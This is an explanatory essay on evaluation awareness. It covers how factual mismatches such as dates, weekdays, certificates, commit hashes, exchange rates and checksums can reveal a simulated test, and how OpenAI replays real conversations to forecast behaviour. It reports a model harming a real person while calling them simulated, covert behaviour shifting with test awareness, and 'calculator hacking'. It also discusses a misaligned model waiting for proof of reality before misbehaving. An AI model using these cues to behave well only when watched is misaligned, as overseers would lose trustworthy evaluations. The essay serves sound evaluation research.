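# How a model's knowledge of the current world makes deployment hard to simulate

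## What a model can know about the present

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when it has the chance to do something harmful. Many of these tests put the model in an invented situation. For instance, the model may be told that it manages email for a bank and be given a mailbox, some files and a request for help from a colleague, although neither the bank nor the colleague exists. The evaluators hope that the model will act as it would in deployment, meaning real use by the public or inside an organisation.

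Even an invented scenario has a date, which determines facts such as who governs the country, which version of a programming library is newest, and roughly what a flight costs. A model can compare the facts in a scenario with what it learned in training or can look up, and a disagreement between them is called a factual mismatch. Researchers disagree about how hard it is to keep mismatches out of a test and how much harm they do. Both disputes depend on what a model can know about the present.

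### Why evaluators imitate deployment

Giving a model a real chance to sabotage an AI company's safety research would be unsafe. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated chance instead, created at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers built a scaffold, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory, to resemble Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as it might run inside Anthropic. A second language model played the human users and wrote the results of the tool calls. None of the four models tested sabotaged the research. This result applies to a real laboratory only to the extent that the models behaved as they would in one.

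Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition (right or wrong) that it is being tested, threatens this link. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which announces a new version of the company's automated testing tool, raises the concern that a model may act more cautiously during a test than in use, so that the test overestimates its safety. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that covert behaviour in this experiment rose when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation and fell when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is evidence that such reasoning affects covert behaviour.

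The size of the effect varies a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments. In some, steering a model's awareness of being evaluated changed its behaviour by different amounts, and even in different directions, depending on the model. In another, adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. So a model's recognition of a test can distort the result, but it doesn't necessarily make the test worthless.

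Researchers call a model's awareness of being tested "verbalised" when the model states it in its reasoning or output. A model's silence is only weak evidence that it has not noticed the test. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AISI comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned the subject unprompted less often. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists remedies that include keeping information about evaluations out of training and suppressing the awareness itself. Evaluators can also make the test resemble deployment, which is the remedy that a model's knowledge of the present affects most.

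### Four sources of knowledge about the present

**Training data.** A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The model may know a great many facts from before that date, and it can use them without calling a tool, so a log of tool calls won't show when it checks something against memory. How out of date this knowledge is depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026 for that model. It lists a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company still offers. In October 2026, one model in use can therefore be about three months out of date and another about twenty.

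A model's knowledge also doesn't end cleanly at one date. Anthropic lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff can differ drastically from the reported one and can vary from one resource to the next. For example, a model with an advertised cutoff in 2023 might know only the tax code of 2022. The mismatch comes partly from imperfect removal of duplicate documents and partly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose dated releases contain a lot of older material.

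A model also can't reliably report where its own knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares three dates for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024, the benchmark's questions placed the end of reliable knowledge at September 2023, and the model gave its own cutoff as September 2021. Its refusal rate rose from 5.9% to only 32.2% on questions about later events. It still answered most of them, so stale knowledge can enter a conversation without anyone noticing.

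A model's sense of the current year is out of date in a similar way. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) measured it through verb tense. The study gave models the phrase "In 1960 there", varied the year, and recorded the first year for which the present or future tense became more likely than the past. Across 13 base models (models without any training to follow instructions), that year fell on average 0.85 years from the cutoff. When a prompt stated a different current year, the models gave that year in 94.6% of cases if asked directly, but their verb tenses changed to match in only 1.7%. A model may therefore repeat today's date correctly while parts of it still treat the recent past as the future. The 13 base models had at most 20 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the much larger systems that evaluators worry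 about most.

**The system prompt and other text in context.** The system prompt consists of the operator's instructions placed before a conversation. It often includes the date. The software developer Simon Willison describes a line beginning "The current date is" as common to almost every model from every provider. The prompt can also include news. Anthropic put a notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about events after the model's cutoff, which adds that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Willison also reports that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. This factual mismatch was common enough in ordinary deployment that Anthropic wrote a sentence to deal with it. Anthropic dropped the sentence from the 4.7 prompt once the reliable cutoff had moved to January 2026.

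Text in a model's context is only as reliable as its author, and an evaluator can make up a date. The model can check the text for contradictions, such as an email that replies to a message dated a week later. A missing date proves little, since Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the prompts for its apps do not apply to the API, which developers use to build their own products.

**Retrieval** means fetching outside text, such as search results, into the model's context while it works. It can fill the gap between the cutoff and today and show whether the bank in the scenario exists. Live results are about as trustworthy as the web, which includes many undated and outdated pages. In a test, the evaluator may instead answer searches from a snapshot, which is a stored copy of web pages, code or data as they stood on one date, or have a language model make up the results. OpenAI's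 *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists web search among the tools that are hard to reproduce faithfully, because the resources behind it change constantly.

A model with a command line can read the system clock, though whoever runs the machine can set it to any date. The model can also query a package registry, a public catalogue of software such as PyPI for Python, where the newest release gives an earliest possible date for the present. A website's security certificate has a start date and an expiry date that bracket the present, and an outsider cannot forge its signature without a secret key.

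A valid certificate would be the best of this evidence if the model could be sure that the cryptographic check had really run, but in many tests it has not. A tool simulator, which is a language model that makes up tool responses, can write out a valid-looking certificate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which this happened. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 reasoned that a practice network could not hold a genuine certificate for the code-hosting site GitHub, and wrongly concluded that it had reached the real site. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, considered the possibility that the "ok" from its certificate check was made up, which it was. Mythos 5 also wondered whether the exercise redirected the package registry PyPI to a local copy, but a local copy would not have shown that it was in a test,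 because ordinary companies run them too.

### Cues from the environment and cues from the task

Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cues that can reveal a test. Environment-driven cues come from how the evaluators built the scenario. Anthropic's examples include implausible users, inconsistent tool responses and obviously planted temptations. Task-driven cues come from what the model is asked or given the power to do, such as exercising unusual authority or accessing sensitive information.

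Factual mismatches are environmental cues. An evaluator can correct a wrong version number or an impossible date without changing what the test asks of the model. Task-driven cues are harder to fix this way. For example, a test of whether a model abuses authority has to give the model some authority. Anthropic admits that the boundary is not always clear in practice. For instance, a model given control over a company's payments might find both that power and the thin description of the company suspicious.

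Getting the facts right does not always make a test look real. When Souly and colleagues ran everyday coding tasks through their scaffold, the models could barely tell the transcripts from real ones. They recognised the sabotage scenarios much more readily, often citing the high stakes, and correcting every date would not have changed that. Souly and colleagues also point out that a task equally common in tests and deployment should arouse the same suspicion in both, so the test remains a fair sample of behaviour. The same reasoning applies to facts. A cue matters to the extent that it is more common in tests than in real use.

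### What a mismatch proves

Bayes' rule makes that comparison exact. The odds of a test are the probability that the session is a test divided by the probability that it is real. After a mismatch they become:

posterior odds of a test = prior odds × P(mismatch given test) / P(mismatch given deployment)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 10% belief that it is in a test, and that mismatches occur in 60% of tests and 2% of real sessions. A mismatch is then 30 times as likely in a test as in a real session. Of 1,000 sessions, 100 are tests, 60 of which contain a mismatch, and 900 are real, 18 of which contain one. Seeing a mismatch therefore raises the model's belief that it is in a test to 60 out of 78, or about 77%.

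If the model's knowledge is stale, so that it finds mismatches in 60% of real sessions too, the ratio is 1 and the model's belief should stay at 10%, however glaring the mismatch looks. The two cases differ only in the mismatch rate in real deployment, which an evaluator who studies only tests never sees.

By the same rule, a session without any mismatch should lower the probability that it is a test, from 10% to about 4% with the first set of invented numbers. Several mismatches multiply the ratio only when they are independent. If a model mistakenly assumes the year is 2025, the clock, the certificate and the newest package will all seem wrong to it for that one reason, so they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

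Some mismatches between a model's memory and a scenario deserve more weight because outdated memory can't explain them. If a model's training data runs to June 2026 and the scenario presents March 2025 as today, the model has data from after the scenario's date. This should rarely happen in real use, since real sessions take place after the training cutoff.

Models do not always reason this way. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated an incident in which Mythos 5, during a cyber evaluation with access to the real internet, targeted a real software maintainer and described that person as simulated. They later asked the model whether the maintainer was real and catalogued the bad arguments in its answers. In 12% of answers, the model argued that timestamps from 2026 showed the environment was synthetic, although it was in fact 2026. In about 1%, it argued that the environment was a high-quality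 fake because independent sources all agreed on 2026. The researchers reply that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against simulation. If a model counts both agreement and disagreement between sources as signs of a test, checking the sources cannot change its conclusion.

The simplest form of the error is date confusion, in which a model refuses to accept that the current date is well after its training data ends. Google's Gemini 3 has done this. Models also sometimes suspect they are in a simulation while doing real work, as they did in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal deployment traffic, according to a figure cited by Järviniemi and colleagues. They conclude that when a model says it is in a simulation, that alone is not strong evidence that it is.

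### Three views of the problem

One view is that evaluators cannot build a consistent imitation of the present, because there are too many facts, they change too fast, and a model with search and tools can check more of them than an evaluator can prepare.

Others would reuse data from real deployments instead of inventing details about the present. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays recorded real conversations and has a new model write the next response. The facts in the recording were true when somebody typed them, but the tools behind them may have changed since.

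A third view is that factual slips matter little, because real sessions also contain many mismatches and because the task usually reveals that the session is a test before any date does.

The main factual disagreements between these views are whether a training cutoff helps a model spot a fake present or mainly leads it to doubt the real one, and whether search and live tools let the model detect a test.

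## The view that a consistent imitation of the present is out of reach

*The Argument*, an essay on a website about the limits of evaluation, supports this view on the grounds that the evaluator has to get every detail right, while the model only has to find one mistake. Its examples of a mistake are a date that doesn't match the news, an API response that is inconsistent with the codebase, and a price that contradicts the market.

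The essay ties the problem to "task-environment entanglement", meaning how far a task makes the model engage with the details of its surroundings, so the problem doesn't apply to every test. Summarising a paragraph requires almost no surroundings, but doing a company's purchasing requires suppliers, prices, past orders and a calendar. The model can't do the job if the evaluator leaves these out, and invented ones may contradict one another. The essay argues that people build powerful AI for exactly these highly entangled tasks. It conjectures that the imbalance is fundamental.

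A second essay on the same website, *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, argues that a model may be able to tell a test from a real situation without finding a mistake. The model can estimate how much the situation would have cost to stage, and treat it as real if that is more than an evaluator would spend. One example is a cyber-espionage task in which the model has unrestricted internet access, chooses its own targets and reads whatever it finds. Because the model can choose its approach at random, the evaluator would have to build more than the parts the model is likely to visit.

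*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that evaluators might never test a model with dates a year in the future, which would give it a trivial way to recognise deployment. Checking scenarios one at a time would not reveal this gap, because each test could be perfectly consistent and the problem would lie in the range of dates across all of them.

### Facts that a model can check

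A model can work out the weekday of any date by arithmetic. Whatever its training cutoff, it can therefore detect the error in an email that calls 14 July 2026 a Wednesday, since that date is a Tuesday. An evaluator who changes a date must also change the weekday, phrases such as "next Thursday", payment deadlines, public holidays and the hours at which people send messages.

The model compares news and the names of office-holders with its memory for the period up to its training cutoff, and with search results or a notice in the system prompt for anything later. Inventing news convincingly takes a lot of work because real events leave traces in many places. If a finance minister resigns in the scenario, newspapers should report it, somebody should replace her, and later articles should name her successor. Most scenarios can leave politics out, but a test of an assistant that writes a morning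 news briefing can't.

A software version released after the scenario's date shows that the date is false, but an old version proves little, since many companies run old software. Code history is harder to fake. Git, the most common system for recording changes to code, labels each change (a "commit") with a hash, a string calculated from the files, the author, the dates and the previous commit's hash. If an evaluator alters one date, the hashes of that commit and every later one change. Any bug report or build log that cites one of the old hashes then refers to a commit that doesn't exist. If the code is a copy of a public project, a model with web access can also compare the hashes with the original.

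The price of a laptop varies from seller to seller, so only a large error stands out. Errors in exchange rates are easier to spot because central banks publish the rates every working day. The rates also constrain each other, since the euro-dollar rate multiplied by the dollar-pound rate has to come close to the euro-pound rate. An evaluator who changes a rate also has to change the invoice totals, the tax and the bank balance.

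**Domains and certificates.** Registration records show whether anyone owns a web domain and when it was first registered. The authorities that issue website certificates also enter them in public logs, where a model with web access can look for the certificate it has received. An evaluator can set up the test machine to trust a home-made certificate. Such a certificate is weak evidence of a test, because ordinary companies also use them to inspect their employees' web traffic. A real domain and certificate are cheap to get, but the dates may still look odd. For instance, a supplier founded in 1998 would rarely have a domain first registered last month.

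### Moving one scenario by a month

Suppose an evaluator has a model do the purchasing for a fictional maker of bicycle lights in Leeds. The system prompt gives the date as Tuesday 14 July 2026. A colleague asks for 400 circuit boards from a supplier in Lyon, which has quoted €11,400. At an invented exchange rate of £0.88 per euro, the order costs £10,032. The model may approve orders of up to £10,000, and the manager who approves larger ones is on holiday. The evaluator is testing whether the model splits the order in two to stay under its limit.

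In August, the evaluator wants to run the test on a newer model, so they change the date in the system prompt to 14 August and leave the rest of the scenario as it was.

| Fact in the scenario | On 14 July | On 14 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekday in the system prompt: Tuesday | Correct | Wrong, since it is a Friday |
| Newest email in the mailbox | From that morning | A month old |
| Manager's automatic reply: back on Monday 20 July | Manager is away | Manager has been back for almost four weeks |
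| Supplier's automatic reply: closed today for the national holiday | Correct for France | Wrong |
| Supplier's quote, valid until 31 July | Open | Expired two weeks ago |
| Unpaid invoice, due 30 July | Due in 16 days | 15 days overdue, with no reminder |
| Certificate of the ordering website, valid until 8 August | Valid | Expired |

Some of these slips have innocent explanations, since companies do pay invoices late and forget to renew certificates. Other slips spoil the test even if the model suspects nothing. For example, once the manager is back, the model can just ask for approval, which removes much of the temptation to split the order.

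Moving every date by the same 31 days keeps the intervals intact, but the manager now returns on "Monday 20 August", which is a Thursday. Moving every date by exactly four weeks, so that the current date becomes Tuesday 11 August, keeps the weekdays right too. Neither shift updates facts about the outside world. The French holiday stays on its original date, and the evaluator has to look up the exchange rate and the newest software releases again.

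Even a correct update to one fact can force the evaluator to change several others. Suppose the real rate has fallen to £0.86 per euro. The order now costs £9,804, so the model is allowed to approve it alone and the scenario no longer tests anything. If the evaluator keeps the old rate, a model that can look up exchange rates may notice that it is wrong. Raising the quote to €11,700 brings the order to £10,062 and makes the test work again, but the evaluator then has to put the new figure in the supplier's email, the colleague's request and the purchasing records as well.

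### How small errors add up

Suppose a scenario contains *n* facts that the model could check, and each has a probability *p* of a visible slip. If the slips are independent, the probability of at least one is:

P(at least one slip) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, a scenario with 50 facts has at least one error about 64% of the time, and a scenario with 200 facts about 98% of the time. To reduce that 98% to 5%, the evaluator would have to cut the error rate per fact to about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. The 2% is illustrative, not measured, but the formula shows why carefully checking individual facts is of limited use in a large scenario.

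The assumption that errors are independent matters a lot here, and it is probably the weakest one. In the purchasing example, one wrong date caused most of the errors. Suppose instead that the 50 facts come in five groups of ten, that each group depends on a single setting such as the clock, and that each setting has a 2% chance of being wrong. The average number of errors per scenario is still one, but they come in groups of ten, and only about 10% of scenarios contain any. An evaluator can use this by generating all the dates in a scenario from one clock, which also leaves one thing to check instead of dozens.

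### Slips that evaluators have found

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) gives an unusually detailed list of the clues that exposed a simulation. Its agents ran a simulated habitat with a human crew, and in early runs they worked out that it was simulated. On the first watch, every piece of equipment read zero because the simulated plant had never run, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Sensor timestamps counted up from zero instead of giving a calendar date. Two readings within one watch had the same timestamp, and the crew had placeholder names. One agent read files outside its workspace, found the attack labelled as test material, and refused.

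The researchers responded by running the plant for 24 simulated hours before the first watch, using calendar dates, and moving the clock forward slightly with each tool call. They also gave the crew the names of living astronauts. These fixes changed what the agents wrote in their reports, though the researchers say they can't guarantee that an agent believes the habitat is real. The names also show that borrowing one real fact brings in related facts, since an agent with a search tool could look up where the astronauts are.

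Most of these slips required no knowledge of current events. A clock that stands still is suspicious in any year.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise in which government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested how agents handle fraud and sensitive information. The simulated GitHub search tool didn't support common syntax such as "user:dev_user". Agents often used the real site's syntax anyway, so their knowledge of GitHub conflicted with the simulation. The researchers fixed some of the tools after the test runs but could not fix them all. They recommend copying the syntax of popular platforms to prevent errors and to make models less likely to notice the simulation.

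In English, Seah and colleagues counted at least two instances of one model noticing the test and five of the other, out of 156 tasks each. They attribute much of this, but not all, to the design of the tools. In one case, the model had to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. It did so while describing the task as an exercise with a fictional character, and the request itself may have revealed the test. The counts are low, but they cover only what the models put into words, and one of the two models was a smaller open-weight model.

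The question comes up far more often with other models. In their simulated hacking exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that most models considered, in a majority of samples, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. The models did not necessarily conclude that they were, and a hacking exercise gives a model more reason than most tasks to consider what it is connected to.

### Why harmless fakes are easier to check

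Some mismatches are deliberate. Seah and colleagues wrote only synthetic tools, which imitate an action without performing it. They accepted some loss of realism to avoid unexpected effects on the real world. A test of fraud, for example, can't send money to a real account or a phishing email to a real person.

Zhao and Lin (2026) worked hard to make *DeputyBench* realistic but still had to make this trade-off. The benchmark tests whether agents in a company carry out requests from people who have no authority to make them. Each of the original tasks has its own invented company, which runs on five to seven small servers with working mail, records and business software. The agent's workspace contains months of timestamped command history and files with consistent dates. An automatic scan looks for words such as "honeypot", "sandbox" and "mock", and it stopped the first build with nine findings.

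The account numbers, however, all fail the Luhn check, a checksum that catches mistyped card numbers. The check doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10, so 1230 passes (0 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 10) and 1234 fails (4 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 14). Using numbers that fail keeps real card numbers out of the benchmark, but it also means a model can work out, without any tools, that the numbers are invalid.

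A failed Luhn check is evidence of a fake number only if real numbers of that kind pass it. Real payment card numbers do, so a card number that fails is a strong sign that something is wrong. But many banks don't use the Luhn formula for their account numbers, and about nine in ten arbitrary numbers fail it by chance. A failed check on one of those account numbers is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model is in a test.

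The companies' web domains have a similar problem. Zhao and Lin confirmed that the domains were unregistered when they wrote the tasks, so that no real business would be involved. They avoided the domains reserved for documentation, which many models would recognise at once. A model that could query the registration records would find that its employer's website doesn't exist, but models in DeputyBench can't do this because none of the servers can reach the internet.

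Evaluators have safe alternatives to invalid account numbers and unowned domains. They could register the domains themselves and keep them, so the model would find a real record with a real owner. Account numbers are harder, because a number that passes every check may belong to someone. A bank could set aside valid numbers for testing, but evaluators would need the bank's help.

### How much has to be right

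The argument is weakest when it assumes that every fact in a simulation has to be correct. Souly and colleagues ask only for simulations realistic enough that a model's behaviour in them indicates its behaviour in similar real situations. An error the model never encounters doesn't affect whether a simulation meets that standard.

In a short task, the model sees few of the scenario's facts. Agents in DeputyBench made between 8 and 11 tool calls per run on average, depending on the model. If a model examines only 10 of the 200 facts in a scenario, again with a 2% error rate and independent slips, it has about an 18% chance of encountering at least one slip, compared with 98% if it examines all 200. An evaluator who knows which records a task requires can check those most carefully.

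DeputyBench also provides some evidence that a scenario can contain checkable fakes without provoking open suspicion. A language model judged the transcripts of 13,326 runs and found none in which an agent said it suspected a test. A separate keyword search found one, in which a model called a table's rows "sample/test data". These results suggest that the bad checksums were not an obvious problem for ordinary office work. They don't show that the agents took the companies to be real, because no human checked the judge's verdicts and an agent might have noticed something without mentioning it.

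This reply is much less convincing for long, open-ended tasks, because the evaluator can't predict which facts the model will use. In the espionage example, choosing where to look is part of the job. The same essay suggests restricting the model's access to information, or asking it not to probe its environment too hard. Restricting access makes the test easier to build, but if the model will have open internet access in real use, the test no longer represents that use. (How much difference search and tools make in practice is a separate question.)

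Evaluators also have an advantage, because they can run hundreds of scenarios and learn something from each one in which the model finds no mistake. On the earlier assumptions, 36 out of 100 scenarios with 50 facts would contain no mistakes, so a model that misbehaves whenever it sees no sign of a test would get caught. A more patient model would avoid this by behaving well until it had positive evidence that the situation was real. *If This Were a Test* describes this strategy, and a flawless scenario would not expose such a model unless the scenario also looked too expensive to be fake. I think this is the most serious part of the pessimistic case, but it depends on a model that is both misaligned and disciplined enough to wait. Current models' mistakes about whether they are in a simulation suggest that few could do this reliably.

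The other main reply is that evaluators don't have to invent so much. If the bicycle-light company's scenario uses the real date on the day of the test, then the weekday, the news, the software releases and the exchange rate are already real, and the evaluator only has to invent the company and its staff. But someone has to update the scenario for each run.

Evaluators can copy smaller facts too. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in web pages or emails. It uses the real address that GitHub sends automated messages from, because models already know it from training and can use it to judge whether an email is trustworthy. Its web pages are in HTML, as real pages are, whereas an earlier benchmark used plain text. The aim was to test defences against these attacks fairly, not to hide the test, but the same choices remove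 mismatches with the real world.

Copying real materials helps with more than single facts. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic gave an automated testing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases instead of having it write its own. They measured the realism win rate, which is how often a judge shown one test transcript and one real transcript picks the test as more realistic. In tests of whether models cheat on their tasks, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. That closed more than half of the gap to 50%, the rate expected if the judge couldn't tell the two apart, but the judge still picked the real transcript about two times in three.

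OpenAI's deployment simulation takes this further because, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), even small mismatches between a test and production can make a model realize it is being tested.

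## The view that tests should reuse real deployments

Evaluators who copy a real deployment get consistent facts without having to check them. If someone asked an assistant about a late parcel in January 2026, the date, courier and price in their message agree because they come from the same event. An evaluator who invents the parcel has to make sure these details are consistent with each other.

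OpenAI also argues that evaluators who write their own tests have to guess which kinds of misbehaviour to look for. These evaluators tend to choose difficult or provocative situations, so their results are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Testing on a random sample of real conversations reduces both problems, and OpenAI built its deployment simulation on this idea.

### How a replay works

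Suppose OpenAI has one model in use and wants to know how its successor will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
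3. Run an automated audit over the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle on a grading prompt for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

The last step is valuable because it can show that the test was wrong. Most safety tests never face a check like this.

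The new model writes only one response per conversation. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in its estimates. Using a single response also avoids having to invent the user's next message.

### Whether a model notices the replay

OpenAI tested this with GPT-5.2. The model wrote responses in real conversations, in replayed ones, and in six groups of traditional tests that ranged from tests of scheming to competition mathematics. Separate calls to GPT-5.2 then read each full transcript and classified it as real use or a test. OpenAI also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about oversight. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives these results:

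| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

GPT-5.2 mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. OpenAI's impression is that most of these false alarms came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The 5.12% rate for replays is no higher than this baseline, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5.2 caught one replay in twenty. GPT-5.2 mostly recognized the traditional tests by their format.

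The close match between real and replayed conversations is less surprising given that GPT-5.2 was replaying its own traffic. Both sets of conversations came from the same source, and the same model wrote the last response in each, so a perfect replay would match by construction. The result is good evidence that OpenAI's setup left no obvious traces in chat transcripts. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work as OpenAI would use it before a release, when a newer model, trained on later data, has to continue an older model's conversation.

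### What stays true and what goes out of date

A replay keeps whatever the recorded conversation already contains, so the dates and events the user mentions, the software versions in their error messages and any search results the old model fetched all come from the same time.

Anything the new model has to fetch may have changed since the original conversation. Suppose a user asked on Tuesday 20 January 2026 for the cheapest train from Leeds to London "this Friday", and OpenAI replays the conversation in mid-March. A live search can't return fares for that Friday, because the trains have left. If the user had asked about a bug in their code, they have probably fixed it by now, and the package registry lists newer releases. A service they had connected to the assistant may have changed its interface or closed.

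The date in the system prompt is a harder problem, and OpenAI does not report which date it uses in replays. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions system prompt changes only as a complication in comparing different weeks of traffic.

Either choice of date can create a mismatch. If the evaluator keeps the original date, the prompt matches the conversation, but the new model's training data may include events from after that date. If the evaluator uses the current date, the prompt matches the model's knowledge and live search results, but "this Friday" now refers to the wrong week. The conversation then looks like one that somebody has returned to after two months. People do return to old conversations, so this second mismatch is fairly weak evidence of a test.

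Evaluators can avoid the conflict by replaying only conversations that took place after the new model's training cutoff. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so before releasing it, Anthropic could have replayed conversations from July and August with their original dates. This only works if the developer has enough traffic from those few weeks.

OpenAI used older conversations than that rule might suggest. It based its forecast for GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2 conversations recorded between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, then compared the forecast with real conversations from 12 to 26 March, about six to fifteen weeks later. OpenAI now thinks more recent conversations might have worked better. In its data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, though system prompt updates may explain some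 of this.

### Rebuilding the tools

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chat because a single response can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and services. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, so OpenAI uses a tool simulator. OpenAI took about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final response in each. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses, using four aids.

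The simulator can use the recording of the original session. If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result, and if the call is only similar, it can adapt that result. The recording also preserves failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The recording is less useful when the new model's actions differ greatly from the old one's.

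OpenAI also restores the codebase to the commit the employee was working from, including files they had not yet committed. The simulator can run commands on this copy and return the actual output, as long as the commands don't need the network or anything else outside the copy. A codebase is one of the hardest things to fake, and here the code, its history and its commit hashes are all genuine.

The simulator can also search a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions to find what a tool's output normally looks like. It also has read-only access to network services, so it can look up what a service would probably have returned without changing anything. This access can bring back the problem of dates, because unless the service keeps old versions of its data, the simulator can look up only the present state and has to guess the earlier one.

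To measure realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 the beginning of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Both endings continued the same session, so GPT-5.4 could not use the task itself as a clue. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

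This is strong evidence that a tool simulator can produce convincing text, but OpenAI sampled only sessions for which it had the full state of the code, and the codebase aid works best in those sessions. The judge also read finished transcripts, so it couldn't run extra commands to check for a simulation, as a suspicious agent could. GPT-5.5, the model under test, may also notice things that GPT-5.4 misses.

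### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and made similar estimates in hindsight for earlier models. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast is 15 or about 6.7.

The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed a lot between models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares them with an older method, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the older method did so in 7.

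The replays did less well against a much simpler forecast that OpenAI also tried, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They were more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the replays came closer in 8 of those. So replays add the most where a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also where a developer most needs a warning.

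The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate.

OpenAI looked for the cause by having GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. This removes any difference between the old conversations and the new ones, so the remaining error comes from either the replay setup or random variation. The setup caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main fault was generating responses through a different software pipeline from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this.

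The miss is a reason not to rely on detection rates alone. A replay may look real to a model and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, because a difference in the software can change the model's behaviour without making it suspicious. Finding a behaviour is also easier than measuring how often it occurs. OpenAI's audit, for example, would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

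### What recorded conversations leave out

OpenAI's chat forecasts use a filtered sample of ChatGPT traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* excludes enterprise customers, API developers, people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and every conversation with an attached file. Attached contracts, invoices and spreadsheets contain many of the facts that a model could check, so the main results provide little evidence of how well a replay handles attachments.

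Recorded conversations can also miss rare failures. By the same formula as for slips in a scenario, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still recommends adversarial tests for rare but serious risks. Evaluators could also sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling, but only if the recordings contain conversations that could trigger the failure.

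### Replays by outsiders

Only the developer has the recordings, so a government institute or a university can't replay last month's ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI therefore tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations, could replace them. Volunteers contributed the WildChat conversations in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

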